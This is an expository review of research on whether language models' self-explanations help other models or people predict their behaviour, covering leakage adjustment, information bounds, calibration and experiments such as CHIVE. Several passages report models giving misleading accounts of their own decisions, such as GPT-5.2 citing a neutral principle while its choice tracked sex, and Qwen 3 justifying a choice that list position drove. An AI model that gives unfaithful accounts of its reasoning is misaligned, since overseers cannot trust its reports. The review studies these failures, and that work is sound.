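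The researchers also ran the classifier experiments with the class names hidden. The simulator had to choose between labels such as "Class_0" and "Class_1", and could work out their meanings only from the examples and explanations. This prevents it from solving the task directly, but an explanation can then score well just by revealing what the labels mean. To demonstrate this, the researchers added a deliberately empty explanation, called classes-as-concepts, that merely names the class. It explains the output "surgeon" by the concept "surgeon" when the real names are visible, so when they are hidden it links Class_0 to "surgeon" and reveals the label's meaning. It outscored every real method. Banning the class names from explanations wouldn't solve the problem, since a synonym would reveal the same thing.

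### Leakage

Classes-as-concepts is a case of leakage, in which an explanation reveals the answer without saying anything about how the model decides. The problem is most severe when the simulator has to predict the very answer being explained. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed a correction for this kind of test in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. They didn't want to ban leakage, because good explanations often make the answer obvious. By their estimate, explanations written by people leaked the answer about 85 per cent of the time in a set of common-sense questions, and about 97 per cent in a dataset about whether one sentence implies another.

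Their simulator predicts each answer three times, from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. If it succeeds with the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking. Within each group, leaking and non-leaking, they calculate how much accuracy improves when the explanation is added to the input. Let n₁ be the number of leaking explanations and n₀ the number of others. Let a be 1 if the simulator is right with both input and explanation, and 0 otherwise, and let b be the same for the input alone. Then

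LAS₁ = (1/n₁) Σ (a − b) over the leaking explanations,

LAS₀ = (1/n₀) Σ (a − b) over the non-leaking explanations,

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁).

The leakage-adjusted score gives equal weight to the explanations that leak and those that don't, which prevents the larger group from dominating. Suppose 85 of 100 explanations leak, and that explanations improve accuracy by 20 points in the leaking group and reduce it by 5 points in the other. The ordinary gain is 16.25 points, but the leakage-adjusted score is 7.5.

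Adjusting for leakage made a large difference. With one model's explanations, the simulator correctly predicted 93.72 per cent of that model's answers about pairs of sentences, but the leakage-adjusted score was −15.83 points. The explanations that didn't leak tended to mislead the simulator. Human-written explanations scored 4.31 points on the same data. When Hase and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate explanations, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer.

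The equal weights also make the score imprecise when few explanations don't leak. If 97 per cent of 1,000 explanations leak, half of the score depends on the remaining 30, and its standard error could easily be 4 or 5 points. If every explanation leaks, n₀ is zero and the score is undefined. The test for leakage is crude too. A simulator that guesses between two answers will be right half the time, and the explanations in those cases will count as leaking even if they contain no information. Three of the researchers took the simulator's place for 600 examples. Their judgements of leakage had a correlation of 0.53 with the model's, but the correlation for the improvement on individual examples was only 0.29.

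Jiang and colleagues took a different approach in RORA, which tries to remove the leaked part and score what remains. It has three stages:

1. A small, simple model learns to predict the answer from the explanation alone. Because it is too simple to follow an argument, it relies on giveaway words, which a standard attribution method then identifies.
2. A language model rewrites the passages containing those words, producing one version of the explanation for each possible answer.
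3. A larger model learns to predict the correct answer from the question and any of these versions. A penalty during training pushes it to use only features that work equally well in every version, so it has to disregard the giveaway words.

The score is this model's log-probability for the correct answer minus the log-probability assigned to it by a model that sees only the question. It estimates conditional V-information for readers who can't use leaked words.

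Jiang and colleagues tested RORA on yes-or-no questions such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The original explanation lists relevant facts, for instance that he is a person and that people can ride horses. They compared it with the same facts followed by "The answer is True", with a restatement of the question and answer, and with the answer alone. A good measure should give high scores to the two explanations that contain the facts and low scores to the other two. The table shows average scores for RORA, RORA without its protection against leakage, REV (the earlier measure based on V-information) and leakage-adjusted simulatability. Only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

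| Explanation | RORA | RORA without protection | REV | Leakage-adjusted simulatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.115 | 0.121 | −0.038 | 0.024 |
| Facts and answer | 0.119 | 0.673 | 0.145 | undefined |
| Question and answer restated | 0.043 | 0.505 | −0.005 | 0.131 |
| Answer alone | 0.038 | 0.673 | 0.147 | undefined |

Only RORA ranked the explanations as intended. Its scores for individual explanations also correlated better with human judgements (0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV). But the result depends on how strictly RORA detects giveaway words and on the size of the training penalty. With a very large penalty, all the scores fell towards zero.

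RORA could undervalue accurate self-explanations. If a model rejects every job applicant with a biology degree and its explanations state this rule, the word "biology" would predict rejection from the explanation alone. RORA's first stage might then treat the word as leakage, although it names the model's real criterion. An accurate explanation looks more like leakage when the target model's rule is simpler.

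Counterfactual tests that show the simulator the original answer in both conditions avoid the most obvious leakage, but not all of it. When the target model usually gives the same answer to the new input, a text that emphatically repeats the original answer can lead the simulator to the right prediction without giving any reasons. Experimenters can measure this effect by replacing the explanation with a sentence such as "The answer is no, and I am confident of that." They should then credit the real explanation only for what it adds beyond that sentence. The model must also write its explanation before it sees the test inputs, because otherwise it could include its answers to them.

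### How much information a sample can establish

Researchers might prefer a method that never overestimates the information, even at the cost of underestimating it. McAllester and Stratos prove that such guarantees are severely limited. Take any method that estimates mutual information from N samples and whose result is, with 99 per cent probability, no higher than the truth, whatever the data are like. For N of at least 50, its result will almost always be at most

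2 ln N + 5

nats, however much information there really is.

The proof depends on values that occur only once in a sample. Suppose we draw N texts and all are different. The sample would look the same whether the texts came from a practically unlimited supply or from a fixed list many times larger than N². The fixed list has much lower entropy, and mutual information can't exceed entropy. A method that never overestimates must therefore keep its estimate at or below the list's entropy, which grows only with the logarithm of N.

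With 7,000 samples, the limit is 22.7 nats, or about 33 bits. This doesn't affect yes-or-no answers, which contain at most 1 bit each, but it matters for free text. Without assumptions about the data, guaranteeing that an explanation provides 100 bits about a long summary would take about 90 trillion samples.

Contrastive estimators have a lower ceiling. They test how well a model can pick out the true match for an item from K candidates. If f is the model's score for how well a candidate fits, the estimate is the average of

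log [ f(true match) / ((1/K) Σ f(candidate)) ].

Because the true match is one of the candidates, the sum in the denominator is at least f(true match). The ratio can't exceed K, so the estimate can't exceed log K, even if the model picks the right candidate every time. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) found that contrastive estimates vary little from sample to sample but are far too low when the true information is large and K is small, while another estimator was right on average but varied widely. In one of McAllester and Stratos's experiments, with K = 128, the true value was 106.29 nats and the contrastive estimate was 4.85, which is ln 128. Subtracting one model's loss from another's gave 104.18, although that method comes with no guarantees.

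Anwar and colleagues use an estimate of this type to measure how much a model's reasoning reveals about its output. They compare an output's probability given its own reasoning with its average probability over 16 pieces of reasoning for the same prompt, so the estimate can't exceed log₂ 16 = 4 bits. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) describes a newer variant that approaches other known lower bounds as K grows. But McAllester and Stratos's theorem applies to every method that guarantees a lower bound, whatever its formula.

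The difference between two losses is easier to estimate. For a single loss that can't exceed F, McAllester and Stratos give a margin of error of

F √(ln(2/δ) / 2N),

where δ is the probability that the margin is too small. Suppose a simulator never gives any answer a probability below 1 per cent, so that F is 6.64 bits. With 7,000 independent predictions and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.11 bits. A gain is the difference of two losses, so it could be off by up to twice as much, which is more than a gain of 0.17 bits. This is a worst case, and comparing the two losses item by item usually gives a much smaller error. But it shows why a few hundred predictions may not be enough to detect a small gain in bits. More predictions reduce only this sampling error. They don't change D₀ − D₁.

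### Miscalibration

Part of a simulator's excess loss comes from stating probabilities that don't match how often it is right. This part cancels out of the estimate if it is the same with and without the explanation, but an explanation can make a simulator much more confident and only slightly more accurate. Suppose a simulator is right 72.5 per cent of the time without the explanation and gives each guess a probability of 75 per cent. With the explanation, it is right 75 per cent of the time but gives each guess a probability of 95 per cent. Its loss rises from 0.85 to 1.14 bits, so the measured gain is −0.29 bits even though its guesses have improved.

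Researchers can correct this by adjusting the probabilities, using a separate set of cases to work out the adjustment for each condition. In the example, this would turn 95 per cent into 75 per cent and 75 per cent into 72.5 per cent, and change the gain to 0.04 bits. Hase and colleagues based their main score on correct predictions because their simulator's probabilities were poorly calibrated. They then adjusted the probabilities to measure leakage on a finer scale. The adjustment typically changed their scores by less than 1 point.

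The adjusted gain is the better figure to report for estimating the information in the explanation, but the unadjusted loss better describes what happens to a reader who becomes overconfident and has nobody to correct the probabilities.

### Small denominators

A small denominator magnifies the noise in normalized simulatability gain, so Mayne and colleagues regard the choice of simulators and inputs as critical. For Gemma 3 12B, the normalized gain across all seven datasets was 33.7 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval about 5 points wide. On moral dilemmas alone it was −30.4 per cent, with an interval 27.5 points wide. A dataset with a seventh as many cases should have an interval about 14 points wide, so sample size explains only part of the difference. A small denominator may explain some of the rest.

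The estimate also depends on whether researchers average across datasets before or after normalizing. For example, explanations might raise accuracy from 50 to 60 per cent on one dataset and lower it from 95 to 94 per cent on another of equal size. The normalized gains are 20 and −20 per cent, which average to zero. But if the researchers average the accuracies first, accuracy rises from 72.5 to 77 per cent, a normalized gain of 16 per cent. Both calculations are correct, but the first gives a one-point loss on the easy dataset as much weight as a ten-point gain on the hard one.

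### Randomness in the target model

If a target model sometimes answers yes and sometimes no to the same question, even a perfect simulator will often be wrong. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect of this by having two target models answer every counterfactual question many times. They then calculated how well an oracle would do that knew each model's most common answer to each question and always predicted it. The oracle's normalized gain would be 77.8 per cent for Qwen3-32B and 91.0 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. (Given the simulators' accuracy without explanations, this means that the oracle would be right about 94 and 97 per cent of the time.)

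The measured gains were 35.6 and 34.9 per cent, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall, as Mayne and colleagues conclude. But it does affect the comparison between the two models. Their explanations score about the same on the ordinary scale, but Qwen3-32B's achieved 46 per cent of the gain possible for that model and Gemma 3 27B's only 38 per cent.

A ceiling of this kind will be too high if it is estimated from only a few repeated answers. If a model answers yes or no with equal probability, no forecast can be right more than half the time. But in a sample of five answers, the more common one makes up 69 per cent on average, so an oracle scored on the same five answers would seem to do much better than chance. To avoid this, researchers can use half of the answers to find the most common one and the other half to score that prediction.

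With log loss, randomness in the behaviour adds the same unavoidable amount to L₀ and L₁, so it cancels in the difference, but it still limits how large the gain can be.

### Checks for a sound study

A study should report each simulator's loss or accuracy both with and without the explanation, because the difference alone doesn't show whether the baseline was weak. It should include the strongest simulators available and write the prompt without the explanation as carefully as the prompt with it. For example, both prompts could include how often the target model keeps its answer. If the gain then disappears, the explanation had mainly been correcting the simulator's poor assumption about how often answers change.

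The simulator may be unable to use even a good explanation. Researchers can test this by building a target whose rule they know, such as a program that answers yes for every patient over 60 with high blood pressure, and giving the simulator that rule. The simulator should then predict the target's answers almost perfectly. If it doesn't, a small gain from a real self-explanation is uninformative, because the simulator may have failed to use the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* recommends including tasks that simulators can't solve from general knowledge and cases where the target model makes mistakes, since both make it harder to predict correctly without the explanation.

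Other controls replace the explanation with text that shouldn't help, such as a confident restatement of the answer or an explanation of an unrelated case. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* includes a control explanation with randomly chosen features. It also tests lists of important features that a language model rewrote in more fluent prose. The rewriting didn't necessarily help the simulator, so good style alone is unlikely to explain a large gain. Explanations of the same answer by other models are a stricter control, because they can be just as sensible as the original.

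For scores in bits, researchers should calibrate the simulator separately in each condition, on cases they don't use for the final result. They should also ask the target model each question several times to estimate the ceiling. Confidence intervals need to account for counterfactual inputs that share an original case and explanation. A hundred predictions based on ten explanations are much weaker evidence than a hundred predictions that each have their own explanation.

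## How much do current models' self-explanations help prediction?

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models released in 2025, and every model's explanations improved the simulators' average accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. These gains were 11.0 to 36.5 per cent of the largest possible gain (NSG), so with the most helpful explanations the simulators made about a third fewer errors. Six of the seven datasets were tables of records on heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, staff turnover, income and bank marketing. The seventh consisted of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars.

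The target models were often wrong, so a simulator couldn't do well just by working out the correct answer. Qwen 3 32B was right on only 55.1 per cent of cases in the six datasets with known answers, but its explanations still had an NSG of 35.6 per cent, one of the highest in the study.

### Model size and reasoning

Larger models explained themselves better up to a point. The table lists each model's NSG, with models ordered from smallest to largest within each family. The 95 per cent confidence intervals extend about 2 or 3 points either way.

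| Family | Models | NSG (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters | 11.0, 15.8, 24.2, 29.2, 33.9, 35.6 |
| Gemma 3 | 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters | 17.5, 36.5, 33.7, 34.9 |
| GPT-5 | nano, mini, 5.2 | 32.8, 34.3, 34.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | Haiku, Sonnet, Opus | 26.8, 33.8, 28.4 |
| Gemini 3 | Flash, Pro | 30.8, 28.4 |

Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, had the highest score, and the commercial models showed no clear trend with size. Part of the variation in scores comes from the baseline, which is simulators' accuracy without explanations. The baseline was higher for Claude Opus 4.5 than for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (74.0 against 72.5 per cent), but accuracy with explanations was about the same (81.4 against 81.8 per cent). With Sonnet's baseline, Opus would have scored 32.2 per cent instead of 28.4.

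Mayne and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 at four levels of reasoning effort. More reasoning before the answer helped slightly for Sonnet and not at all for GPT-5.2. The Qwen 3 models' short explanations helped simulators more than their reasoning traces did, and Mayne and colleagues suggest two reasons. Only the explanations respond to a request to name the important features, and the useful parts may be harder to find in a much longer trace.

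The models also rated their confidence in each answer as high, medium or low. Explanations raised simulators' accuracy by 11.9 points for high-confidence answers, 10.2 for medium and 4.5 for low. But the low-confidence answers, about 2 per cent of the total, were correct more often than the others. A model's stated confidence was therefore a better guide to whether its explanation would help a simulator than to whether its answer was right.

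### Where explanations misled every simulator

NSG varied widely between subjects. It was by far the lowest on moral dilemmas, where all four Gemma 3 models and the two smallest Qwen 3 models had significantly negative scores, meaning that their explanations made readers' predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues found similarly weak results on questions designed to reveal social bias. One question describes a professor and a truck driver who are raising money for a community centre. The driver asks for advice, the professor makes mistakes in the paperwork, and the model has to say who is incompetent. On such questions, Qwen 3 32B had an NSG of 9.4 per cent and Gemma 3 27B 2.9 per cent, compared with about 35 per cent for each in the main experiment.

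They call an explanation highly misleading if all five simulators predict wrongly after reading it. This happened in 15.1 per cent of cases for Qwen 3 0.6B, 12.9 per cent for Gemma 3 1B, and between 5.8 and 8.8 per cent for the larger models they list. If five simulators were each wrong 18 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, all five would be wrong in only about 0.02 per cent of cases. Their errors must therefore have a common cause. The explanation isn't always that cause, because the definition also covers cases where the simulators would have been wrong without it.

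One of GPT-5.2's explanations does seem to have been misleading. A self-driving car with failed brakes would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers of deaths it followed the principle of not taking active measures. In the counterfactual version, the men and women were swapped, and GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. It let the men die both times, but its explanation did not mention sex. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question. Each model answered each version only once, so a single reversal could be due to chance. Even so, a reader who trusted the stated principle would have made the wrong prediction.

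To find out which features the models explain badly, Mayne and colleagues compared how often all the simulators failed when a feature changed and when it didn't. In the breast cancer data, these failures were 1.83 times as common when only one of the two patients had received radiotherapy. In the income data, they were 1.6 times as common when education differed, but no more common when race, sex or age differed. They conclude that the models mainly struggled to describe how they used relevant features, and were not hiding social bias. This is reasonable as an average, but it doesn't rule out hidden bias in individual explanations. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed one income prediction when a person's race and marital status changed, and its explanation had mentioned neither.

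### Human readers

All of these results come from language models acting as simulators. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* tested people instead. Its 28 volunteers, all students with good English, saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question that required some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. They then guessed GPT-4's answer to a follow-up question, first without an explanation and later with one.

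People's accuracy rose from 61.4 per cent without explanations to 63.4 per cent with them. That is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, a difference small enough to be chance. Explanations helped most when the follow-up question added background facts, raising accuracy from 76 to 82 per cent. When the follow-up reversed an assumption behind the original question, accuracy was worse than tossing a coin, at 36 per cent without explanations and 40 per cent with them.

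Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. If their probability estimates rose just as sharply, their log loss could have gone up even though their guesses were slightly better.

The volunteers' notes suggest when explanations help prediction. One explanation mentioned a programme offering free or cheap school lunches to eligible pupils, and a reader used the eligibility criterion to predict the answer about how many pupils are guaranteed lunch. Another reader abandoned a correct prediction after reading that mail carriers have a safer job than some others. The reader inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, but it did not.

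The same paper reports much larger gains when language models were the simulators. Explanations raised accuracy by about 31 points on average for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15 points for GPT-4.1. But these simulators could decline to guess, and the researchers counted that as a wrong answer. In one typical comparison, GPT-3.5 Turbo predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions that GPT-4 had written. Explanations raised its accuracy from 47.6 to 80.7 per cent, mostly because it guessed on 91.4 per cent of the questions instead of 56.6 per cent. On the questions where it guessed, its accuracy rose only from 84.3 to 88.2 per cent. Replacing the missing guesses with coin tosses would have reduced the overall gain from 33 points to 16.

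One result suggests that explanations do more than push every simulator to guess that the answer will stay the same. When given an explanation, GPT-4.1 was less likely to predict that GPT-4 would repeat its original answer, whatever the type of follow-up question. In Mayne and colleagues' study, by contrast, explanations made simulators predict fewer changes.

On the questions that people also answered, the language model simulator made the same prediction as the human reader only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if both had tossed coins. A gain measured with a language model may therefore be a poor guide to how much a person would benefit.

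### Reasons compared with quoted evidence

A self-explanation could also be less useful than pointing to the part of the input that mattered. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compares the two approaches on 1,204 pairs of questions about short passages from Wikipedia. The targets were three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and GPT-5 mini was the simulator. The researchers found the influential parts of a passage by altering it piece by piece and measuring how the target's answer changed. They put the most influential sentence or word into a fixed template, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences".

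The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of answers that the simulator predicted exactly.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence, quoted | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Reason written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Influential evidence, rewritten by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
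| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Reasons written after the answer, which a user gets by asking "why?", helped much less than a quoted sentence. But the test probably favoured quotations, because the simulator's prompt contained both questions and the target's first answer but not the passage. A quoted sentence could therefore help by supplying text the simulator needed to answer the follow-up question, even if it revealed nothing about the target model. Randomly chosen sentences also helped, by 4.5 points for Llama 3, although the most influential sentence helped far more.

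Step-by-step reasoning had the same advantage. In the paper's example of a successful explanation, the model writes in its reasoning that the passage does not mention the "Office of Eastern Medicine". The follow-up question asks when that office was founded, so the explanation practically gives the answer. Llama 3's reasoning also improved the simulator's predictions of the other two models by an average of 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 for Llama 3 itself. Most of the gain therefore came from information about the passage that helped predict any of the three models.

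When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5 mini as the simulator for Llama 3, reasoning still added 17.9 points, but the quoted sentence added only 3.9 and the reason written afterwards added 1.6. The formats ranked differently in Mayne and colleagues' study, where short explanations beat long reasoning traces. Their simulators had the full description of both cases, so a trace couldn't help by filling in missing text.

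### Surprising behaviour in real conversations

People often want an explanation because a model has done something strange, but none of these tests selected for strange behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* introduces CHIVE, a system that finds such behaviour and tests its causes by editing the prompt. It mostly uses real conversations between people and chatbots.

In one of these conversations, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script. The script contained a function called randomNum(max, min), which picks a random whole number from 0 to one less than max and adds min. So randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma wrote that it returns one from 2 to 9.

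CHIVE first samples 30 responses to each prompt. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads them and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30 per cent of them. Gemma made the mistake about randomNum in 26 of its 30 responses. Claude then writes a yes-or-no question about whether a single response shows the behaviour, and this question stays the same for the rest of the investigation.

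Claude then runs about 10 to 15 experiments, changing the prompt and sampling new responses each time. When it renamed the parameters from max and min to a and b, only 1 response in 30 contained the mistake. With the names "upper" and "lower", the error rate was about 57 per cent. When Claude removed everything except the function, the rate stayed high at 93 per cent, so the surrounding code wasn't the cause. Gemma had apparently relied on what the names suggested and ignored the arithmetic. Finally, a judge model scores how well the experiments support the explanation, and the researchers keep only investigations with high scores.

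The experiments also provide questions for a simulation test. Each question states an edit and claims it would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and leave out cases in between. The false claims are plausible because Claude had thought each edit worth testing. The simulator reads the conversation, including the target's response, and estimates the probability that the claim is true.

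The researchers asked Qwen 3 8B and the much larger Qwen 3.5 397B why they had behaved as they did. Without special training, neither model gave explanations that helped any of the five simulators predict its behaviour.

The researchers also tested three tools that read a target model's activations. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and a natural-language autoencoder describes a single activation in prose. The third tool was a sparse autoencoder with a short label for each feature. The next table shows how well three simulators could tell true claims about Gemma 3 27B from false ones. The score is the probability that a simulator rates a random true claim as more likely than a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

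| Simulator's information | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any simulator, and two tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. Varying the number of tool calls didn't help, nor did having another model search overnight for better prompts and settings.

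The simulators used the tools' outputs, but the outputs misled them about as often as they helped. In one early trial, a user asked what goals streamers on the video site Twitch set for themselves, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name that appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions of Gemma's activations mentioned famous streamers. The simulator concluded that Gemma had thought of xqc as a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference, but the change eliminated the behaviour.

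The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but only 3 of the 479 true claims had a description stating that the feature caused the behaviour. In earlier tests where these tools had succeeded, researchers had trained a model to hide something, such as a secret word. The hidden word is easy to notice because it shows up in the activations but nowhere in the conversation. In the randomNum case, the cause is already visible, and the simulator has to work out which of the visible features mattered.

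### Why the results differ

Qwen 3 8B appears in both studies. Its explanations had an NSG of 29.2 per cent in Mayne and colleagues' tests but gave no benefit in the CHIVE test, so the difference isn't due to the target models. CHIVE ran its targets without a separate reasoning stage, but most of the Gemma 3 models, which also lack one, did well in Mayne and colleagues' tests.

The strength of the simulators cannot be the main reason either. Strong simulators have less to gain from explanations, but the two strongest in Mayne and colleagues' study still gained about 5 points, while even the weakest in the CHIVE test gained nothing.

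The type of question probably matters more, and it is the reason *Would this change your answer?* suggests. A patient's record lists about ten features, the explanation says which of them counted, and the new patient differs in one or two of the same features, so a reader can apply the explanation almost mechanically. A conversation has no fixed list of features, and the explanation may not mention the one that an edit changes. Mayne and colleagues' own results are consistent with this, since the gains were much smaller on moral dilemmas and social bias questions than on most of the tabular datasets.

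CHIVE also selects for surprising behaviour, which models may be least able to explain. When researchers gave Qwen 3 8B a list of 14 television shows and asked for a story about two of them, it always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list. In its reasoning, the model explained that the show had been a big hit. But when the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. A reader who believed the model's sensible explanation would have wrongly predicted that it would keep picking the show. Models more often make ordinary decisions about patients or employees for sensible reasons, so the sensible reasons they give for those decisions are more often correct.

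The tests also differ in how much information the simulator has without the explanation. In Mayne and colleagues' test, it gets only a verdict, such as "no heart disease". The CHIVE test leaves less for an explanation to add, because the simulator gets the target's whole response, which may already show how the target approached the task. For example, Gemma's responses about randomNum typically traced the arithmetic correctly before giving the wrong range.

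The balance of outcomes may also contribute. Half of the CHIVE claims are true and half are false, so a text that only makes a simulator more likely to predict "no change" can't improve its accuracy much. The natural-language autoencoder had this effect on Claude Opus 4.8, whose accuracy rose from 74 to 81 per cent on false claims but fell from 73 to 63 per cent on true ones. Mayne and colleagues didn't balance how often the target changed its answer, so some of their gain could come from such a shift, as the earlier figures for Qwen3-32B suggest.

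That shift probably doesn't account for the whole gain. Explanations lowered Gemini 3 Flash's rate of false changes by 5.4 points and raised its overall accuracy by 4.8. Fewer false changes could explain all of that increase only if the targets kept their answers in 89 per cent of the pairs. If they kept them in 70 per cent, Gemini must also have become better at predicting real changes, from about 71 to 75 per cent correct. In that case, the explanations would have carried some information about when the target's answer would change.

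An experiment could separate these factors by applying the CHIVE method to tables, with surprising verdicts in one group and typical ones in another. For now, the evidence supports using explanations as a partial guide to a model's routine decisions about structured cases. An untrained model's account of itself has not been shown to help predict strange behaviour in open conversation. Anyone who can run the model has a better option in a full CHIVE investigation, which costs about one or two dollars in model usage.

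### Explanations that state a prediction

Some explanations directly specify what would have changed the answer, such as "I would have said yes if he had been over 60." Madsen and colleagues' edited résumé was an explanation of this kind. Researchers can check such explanations without a simulator.

A reader may still learn very little from a correct prediction. Suppose a model answers no for a patient aged 45 and would switch to yes at 62. "I would have said yes if he had been 85" is true, but a reader who already expected the switch to come between 46 and 85 learns nothing about where. "I would have said yes if he had been 50" would narrow that range, but it is false. The most useful statement gives the smallest change that would switch the answer, which here is a change to age 62.

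Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* that models have trouble proposing a change that both reverses their answer and is as small as possible. When asked for a change that would reverse the answer, the models usually proposed one that worked but was far larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest such change, they usually proposed one that was too small to reverse the answer.

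Models also do badly when someone else proposes the change. *Would this change your answer?* tested this with multiple-choice questions that included a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. In a second set of questions, about whether the writer of an online post had behaved badly, the cue was the user's opinion. The researchers then asked each model whether removing the cue would change its answer. The correct reply was yes in exactly half the cases.

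Before training, Qwen 3 8B said yes almost every time, so it was right about half the time. Qwen 3.5 397B never said yes about the online posts, so its replies there carried no information, even though half of them were correct. On the multiple-choice questions, it said yes in 19 per cent of the cases where the cue had made the difference and 1 per cent of those where it hadn't, which made it 59 per cent accurate. Those replies carried about 0.08 bits of information out of a possible 1 bit.

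## Does a model's explanation contain anything an outsider could not supply?

People usually know whether they are hungry without observing their own behaviour. Philosophers call this privileged access, and a language model would have it if it knew something about itself that an outsider could not learn from its inputs and outputs. A model can report on itself correctly without such access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a model that, after writing a sentence, could often report its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. But the report followed the style of the sentence. When asked to write something "crazy", the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting was. A different model shown the same prompt and sentence guessed the temperature just as well.

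A self-explanation might likewise help its reader without containing anything private. Let B again be what the simulator sees in every condition, and let O be an outside model's explanation of the same answer. The quantity of interest is

I_V(E → Y′ | B, O),

the number of usable bits that the self-explanation E adds for a reader who already has O. If it is zero, the reader could do without the self-explanation.

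### Swapping the explanations

Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the same question. They used simulators from other families to avoid bias towards models in the simulator's own family. The table shows the NSG with each kind of explanation, averaged over the top models in each family. The last column shows the NSG with the replacement explanations divided by the NSG with the self-explanations.

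| Target models | NSG with own explanation | NSG with outsider's explanation | Difference (points) | Outsider's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 | 92% |

Self-explanations improved predictions more than outsiders' explanations did in every family, and none of the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the difference includes zero. But outsiders' explanations produced about nine-tenths of the gain that self-explanations did. If simulators are right about 71 per cent of the time without an explanation, as in the main experiment, the differences amount to 0.5 to 1.2 extra correct predictions per hundred.

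One case shows how a model's own explanation can predict its behaviour better than another model's. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed her short time at the company, while Sonnet cited a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. The two models gave different answers in the counterfactual version, where the employee had more education and had been at the company longer. All five simulators predicted each model's answer correctly from its own explanation and incorrectly from the other model's.

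The outsiders had never seen the target's other decisions, and each explained its own answer. Their explanations could improve predictions only through general knowledge of how models judge such cases, or by correcting the simulators' tendency to predict too many changes. Most of the gain from self-explanations is therefore not evidence that models know themselves.

It also means that the self-explanations were compared with weak alternatives. Mayne and colleagues' test doesn't establish their conclusion that self-explanations contain information that can't be derived from a model's input-output behaviour. An outsider who had read a hundred of GPT-5.2's decisions might have noticed that time at the company mattered.

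In another respect, the test may understate what self-explanations add. For a reader who can ignore unhelpful text,

I_V(E → Y′ | B, O) = I_V(E → Y′ | B) − I_V(O → Y′ | B) + I_V(O → Y′ | B, E).

The swap test compares the first two terms on the right. The third term, what the outsider's explanation adds to the self-explanation, can't be negative. Suppose one explanation correctly mentions age, the other correctly mentions blood pressure, and each is equally useful for predicting the model's behaviour. The swap test would show no difference, although a reader with both would predict better than a reader with only one. Measuring the quantity directly would require giving simulators the outsider's explanation alone and then both explanations.

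Differences this small are also doubtful for a technical reason. The paper's main text describes excluding simulators related to either the target or the explainer, but its formula for the outsiders' score excludes only those related to the explainer. If the researchers followed the formula, the two scores come from slightly different sets of simulators.

### Self-knowledge or shared habits

Mayne and colleagues interpret the advantage as privileged self-knowledge. A more modest interpretation is that a model's explanations and decisions reflect the same habits because they come from the same weights. If two doctors each wrote a general essay on the risks of heart disease, each essay would probably predict its author's diagnoses better than the other doctor's, even if neither had thought about how they make decisions. GPT-5.2 may likewise emphasise time at the company whenever it discusses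 staff turnover. To test this, researchers could ask the target why *someone* might give this answer. If that text helped simulators as much as the self-explanation, the advantage could be explained without the model having examined itself.

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, so their explanations may simply summarise notes that the outsider hasn't seen. Anyone who could read the notes would have the same advantage. The Gemma 3 models are a useful comparison because they have no separate reasoning stage. Their advantage was the smallest, at 1.7 points, and fell to 0.8 when the researchers included the weakest Gemma model, but it remained statistically significant. Mayne and colleagues call this an introspection effect.

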